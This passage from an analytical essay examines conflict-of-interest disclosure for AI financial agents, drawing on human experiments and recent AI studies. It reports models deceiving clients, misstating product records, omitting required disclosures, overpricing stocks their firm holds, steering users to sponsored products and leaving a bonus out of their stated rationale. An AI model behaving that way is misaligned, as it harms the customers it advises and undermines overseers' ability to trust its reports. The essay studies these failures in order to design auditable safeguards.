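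The register must also penalize commitments that stay sealed, since an agent could claim to have lost the random number whenever a forecast went wrong. Under squared error, the largest penalty for a yes-or-no forecast is 1. If every unopened forecast gets that penalty, the agent can never improve its record by hiding one. For example, a 90% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.81 if the agent opens it and 1 if it doesn't. Quiet withdrawals must count as failures too, or the agent could avoid a bad score by withdrawing a forecast, as an executive can avoid a bad trade by canceling a Rule 10b5-1 trading plan.

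Numbering entries won't help if the deployer can open 1,024 accounts and seal one forecast in each. The register's operator therefore has to know who is behind every account and combine the records of affiliated companies.

An agent could still honestly build a good but useless record by forecasting only things that are nearly certain. To expose this, the register could publish the questions and seal only the answers, but a question that names a small company might itself give traders a tip. It may be better to require one sealed forecast for each trade above a certain size. The agent's trades would then determine what it has to forecast, and an auditor could check for missing forecasts by comparing the list of trades with the register.

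### What a seal proves

A properly opened seal proves that the agent made its forecast by a certain time and didn't change it afterwards. This would prevent a deployer from rewriting its agent's record once the outcome is known, or from claiming that the agent bought a stock because of an estimate it produced a week after the purchase.

Sealing a forecast doesn't prove that the agent believed it. The agent could estimate that a stock is worth $12, seal a forecast of $8 and buy the stock anyway. An auditor without the agent's log would have only the inconsistent purchase as evidence. A correct forecast isn't proof of belief or skill either, because an agent that can trade has a reason to make its forecast come true.

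Nor does the seal show that the agent treated its followers fairly, since it can still buy before advising them.

Revealing the forecast can also become part of a scalping scheme. If the agent reveals a $12 forecast while it still owns the shares, it is recommending them, and a verified record of past successes makes the recommendation more persuasive. A rule could delay the reveal until the agent has sold, but by then the forecast is no use to anyone deciding whether to buy.

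## Does disclosure protect the people who are advised?

In *Capital Gains*, the Supreme Court wanted clients to know about an adviser's trades so that they could judge his motives. Disclosure protects them only if they discount his advice by roughly the right amount, and if the duty to disclose doesn't change his advice. Experiments with human advisers cast doubt on both conditions. The newest experiments, with AI chatbots, suggest that some disclosures work, but probably not the short label that most rules would produce.

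### Coin jars and house prices

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid 147 students either to estimate how much money was in jars or to advise the estimators. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each estimator read an adviser's suggestion before guessing and earned up to $5 for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, and in some sessions the estimator read a note in large bold type disclosing this.

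The six jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows average results from Cain's dissertation, which has the same title as the paper.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
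| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The clearest effect was on the advisers. Their suggestions exceeded their private estimates of the jar's value by $3.32 when the conflict was secret and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Cain offers two explanations. An adviser may raise his number because he expects the estimator to discount it (strategic exaggeration), and he may feel less guilty about misleading her because he knows she has been warned (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

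After a disclosure, estimators strayed about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance. But the advice itself had risen by $4.00.

The evidence that disclosure hurt the estimators is weaker. The increase in their errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed significance. The experiment was also flawed because students tended to underestimate the jars' value. Inflated advice therefore raised their average guess to $18.14, almost exactly the right amount, even though individual guesses varied widely. To address this, Cain also measured errors against the unconflicted advisers' own estimates. On that measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

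A second experiment, with 261 people, used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers saw recent sale prices nearby and kept the same estimator for all four rounds, so they could lose that person's trust. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure, and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time the estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but that advice was also about $19,000 higher.

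People find it hard to discount biased advice even when the warning is blunt. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions shifted the students' answers anyway, and the warnings made no significant difference.

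### Why other experiments disagree

Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge evidence that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce disclosure's perverse effects. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or broker with a conflict of interest often believes her own advice, so a patient or client who looks for signs of lying won't find any. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the criticism is a good one and matters for the AI experiments.

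Competition among advisers may provide some of the protection that people expect from disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition protects clients only if they can find out whether the advice was good. This is easy with a jar of coins but harder with a stock tip, because the followers' own buying raises the price and makes the early feedback misleading.

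Feedback didn't obviously help in the original experiment either. Cain and colleagues announced the true values in the last three rounds, and estimators did no better, though three rounds gave them little time to learn.

### Prices after crypto tips

Market data involve larger sums, but they show less about what anyone knew. The Kelley School of Business summarises a study in which Ken Merkley, Joseph Pacelli, Mark Piorkowski and Brian Williams examined about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent crypto influencers. The tweets covered more than 1,600 crypto assets over the two years to December 2022, and the researchers measured how an asset's price moved after each mention.

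The average return was 1.83% after one day and 1.57% after two. Prices then fell by 1.02% between the second day and the fifth, erasing more than half of the gain. Cumulative returns were −2.24% by day 10 and −6.53% by day 30. By day 90 they were −18.90%, according to a co-author's account of the study in ProMarket. Someone who bought small tokens on the day of the tweet and held them for 30 days would have lost about 7.9%.

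Crypto prices fell heavily in 2022, which may explain part of the losses over longer periods. The fall doesn't so easily explain why tips from self-described experts did worse than other tips, and worse still when those experts had large followings.

The 20,000-share example would produce roughly this pattern if followers bought on the tip and their effect on the price then faded. But the researchers measured prices, not who traded, so they can't show that a particular follower lost money, or that an influencer bought before tweeting and sold as the price rose. The co-author says the results fit pump-and-dump schemes, but also fit influencers who simply believe crypto prices can only go up. A dated list of each influencer's trades would help a lot to distinguish the two, since a believer would usually still be holding the token a month later.

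### Copying trades that everyone can see

Such a list exists on a Nordic trading platform where every user's trades are public. Hull and Qi, in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, collected about 5.7 million trades that 32,000 users made between the platform's launch in 2014 and early 2023. They wanted to know whether users copy the financial influencers they follow, or follow influencers who already invest as they do.

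The platform automatically signed new users up to follow some of its employees, which made this easier to study. Hull and Qi identified seven such employees with trading histories. Users were 15.4 percentage points more likely to follow one of them than to follow another influencer, and the overall rate was about 5%. If users' trades came to resemble those of people they hadn't chosen to follow, that would be a sign of influence.

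Following an influencer raised the overlap between the follower's and the influencer's portfolios by 3.8 percentage points, from a typical 3.5% among people who followed each other's trades. The overlap in monthly purchases rose by only 0.3 points, while the overlap in sales rose by 4.6 points. Followers traded about a day later on average.

These estimates may overstate the copying. Influencers affiliated with the brokerage held more of its own products, which ordinary customers may also buy because the brokerage advertises them to everybody. Hull and Qi also found similar results in users' first month, when users were less likely to have noticed whom they were following. This reassures them that users hadn't selected their own influencers, but it could equally mean that something other than copying caused the overlap.

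If the copying is real, public trades work partly as recommendations. A follower who copies a sale a day late sells after the influencer has got the better price. The data don't include the size of each trade, so the study can't measure how much an influencer moved a price or earned from followers. It also can't measure the effect of disclosure itself, because the platform had no comparison group whose trades were secret. It does show that disclosure didn't remove the conflict of interest. Affiliated influencers traded in ways that earned the brokerage more fees, without getting better returns for the risk they took.

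### Do people discount advice from a conflicted AI?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no better than any other. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, and 22.4% of them picked a sponsored book, about the rate expected by chance. The others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

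| What the chatbot did | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Tried to persuade, with an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Tried to persuade, and concealed that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. The standard errors are consistent with a drop as large as about 12 points, and the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. Even a 12-point drop, however, would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

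Part of the reason may be that the label was on the sponsored book. Conversations most often ended with a sponsored choice when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and the label didn't warn anyone about that. An agent trying to sell its deployer's stock could likewise praise it moderately and be lukewarm about everything else.

Warning labels were similarly ineffective outside shopping. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning of this flattery and its harms changed people's opinion of the chatbot, but even that did not reduce its influence on them.

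The most favorable result for disclosure comes from a study of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Among those who saw no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI made practically no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and how, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

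So telling people what an AI is trying to do can halve its influence. A conflict disclosure in finance would probably do less, for two reasons. First, the instructions on the card included an order to hide the chatbot's goal, which comes close to a confession. Cain and Banker consider this situation unrealistic, and a deployer that merely owns some shares would have no such order to publish. Second, the chatbot had no information about which disclosure each person had seen, so it couldn't push harder to compensate. Cain's human advisers knew about the disclosure and did push harder.

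None of these experiments involved an AI whose deployer held a stock it was recommending. That experiment would be cheap to run.

### Do models reveal a conflict unprompted?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company's interest conflicts with a user's. In one test, models with a mild instruction to favour a sponsor chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. According to the marketing company Goodie's summary of the results, 18 of 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

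Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that when users added a counter-prompt of about thirty tokens, the bias towards sponsored options disappeared in every model. The counter-prompt didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. It also wouldn't reveal a deployer's shareholding that the model didn't know about.

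Even when a model has information about an interest, it may not treat that interest as a conflict. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a trial in which a chief executive would get a bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. The model mentioned the bonus in its reasoning, but the shorter rationale it delivered left the bonus out and gave business reasons, such as better near-term returns from proven products. The paper does not call this deliberate concealment, since a short summary always leaves things out, but either way a person reading the recommendation would not learn of the bonus from it.

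Apollo Research's 2023 insider-trading experiment with GPT-4 is still the usual example of a deceptive trading agent, but that model is now several generations old. A more recent study, *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), tested eight models on 828 simulated cases in which an economic goal conflicted with a rule. In the cases that tested for deception, the models deceived someone 7.0% to 28.1% of the time when they acted.

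Two kinds of case are especially relevant. In one, an agent has 20 minutes to publish a price forecast and must decide which required disclosures to include, including any conflict of interest. In the other, an agent quotes a price for a stock that its own firm holds, and can benefit the firm by quoting too high. The table shows how often each model broke the rule without being asked to, and how often it did so under pressure from another party, such as a manager or client.

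| Model | Omitted a disclosure, no pressure | Omitted a disclosure, pressure | Overpriced the stock, no pressure | Overpriced the stock, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 11% | 0% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 8% | 47% | 2% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 20% | 4% | 33% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 24% | 7% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
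| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 43% | 13% | 62% |

GLM-5's 33% means little because the model took no action in 92% of those cases. The omission scores also cover other required items, such as the reference price, so they don't show how often a model left out a conflict. Another AI model scored the omissions, and it agreed with human judges in 89% of a sample of cases that relied on language.

A model that resists a request to deceive may still deceive someone to make a sale. GPT-5.4, which is a generation behind the GPT-6 models that Robinhood's customers can choose, did well on both tests. But when a client mentioned a competitor's higher return, it misstated its own product's record in 52% of cases, even though nobody had asked it to lie. The other models did so in 31% to 71% of cases.

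Some biases don't correspond to any interest that a deployer could declare. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large US stocks. They report that most of the models preferred the larger companies. But their score measures how consistently a model chose the same side, whether buying or selling, so it is better evidence that the models held firm opinions about large companies than that those opinions were favourable. Either way, a user would get an opinion that the evidence given to the model didn't support.

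### The agent's words or the deployer's records

Separate software should draw conflict disclosures from the deployer's records and attach them to the agent's advice. An agent can report only the positions it knows about, and if the deployer tells it about a holding so that it can disclose it, that information may also influence its advice, as it did for most of the models Ling and colleagues tested under pressure. Software that reads the trading records can disclose the holding to the customer without revealing it to the agent, much as an information barrier separates a broker's researchers from its traders.

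Attaching the notice after the agent has finished writing also makes it harder for the agent to counter the notice in its advice. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, models that knew about the labels sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A deployer could still bring the problem back by rewarding the agent during training for trades by customers who had seen the notice. The agent could then learn to exaggerate just enough to offset the notice, even without feeling morally licensed to do so.

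The notice would need to be specific. A general notice such as "We may hold positions in securities mentioned" resembles the labels that failed. A notice that the deployer bought 20,000 shares this morning at $10.10 and plans to sell them this afternoon is closer to the disclosure that halved the political chatbot's influence. The notice could reasonably include any instruction for the agent to promote particular stocks.

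The best argument for letting the agent disclose in its own words, instead of using a fixed notice, is that the customer can ask it questions. She might ask whether the adviser would still recommend the stock if it owned none. An agent that doesn't know about the holding can at least give an answer that the holding hasn't influenced, unless its training has already biased it towards the deployer's interests.

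Records can also be false or incomplete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the deployer reports, and they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor can check a notice about 20,000 shares against the deployer's brokerage statements, but has no equivalent document for checking an agent's assurance that it has no conflict.
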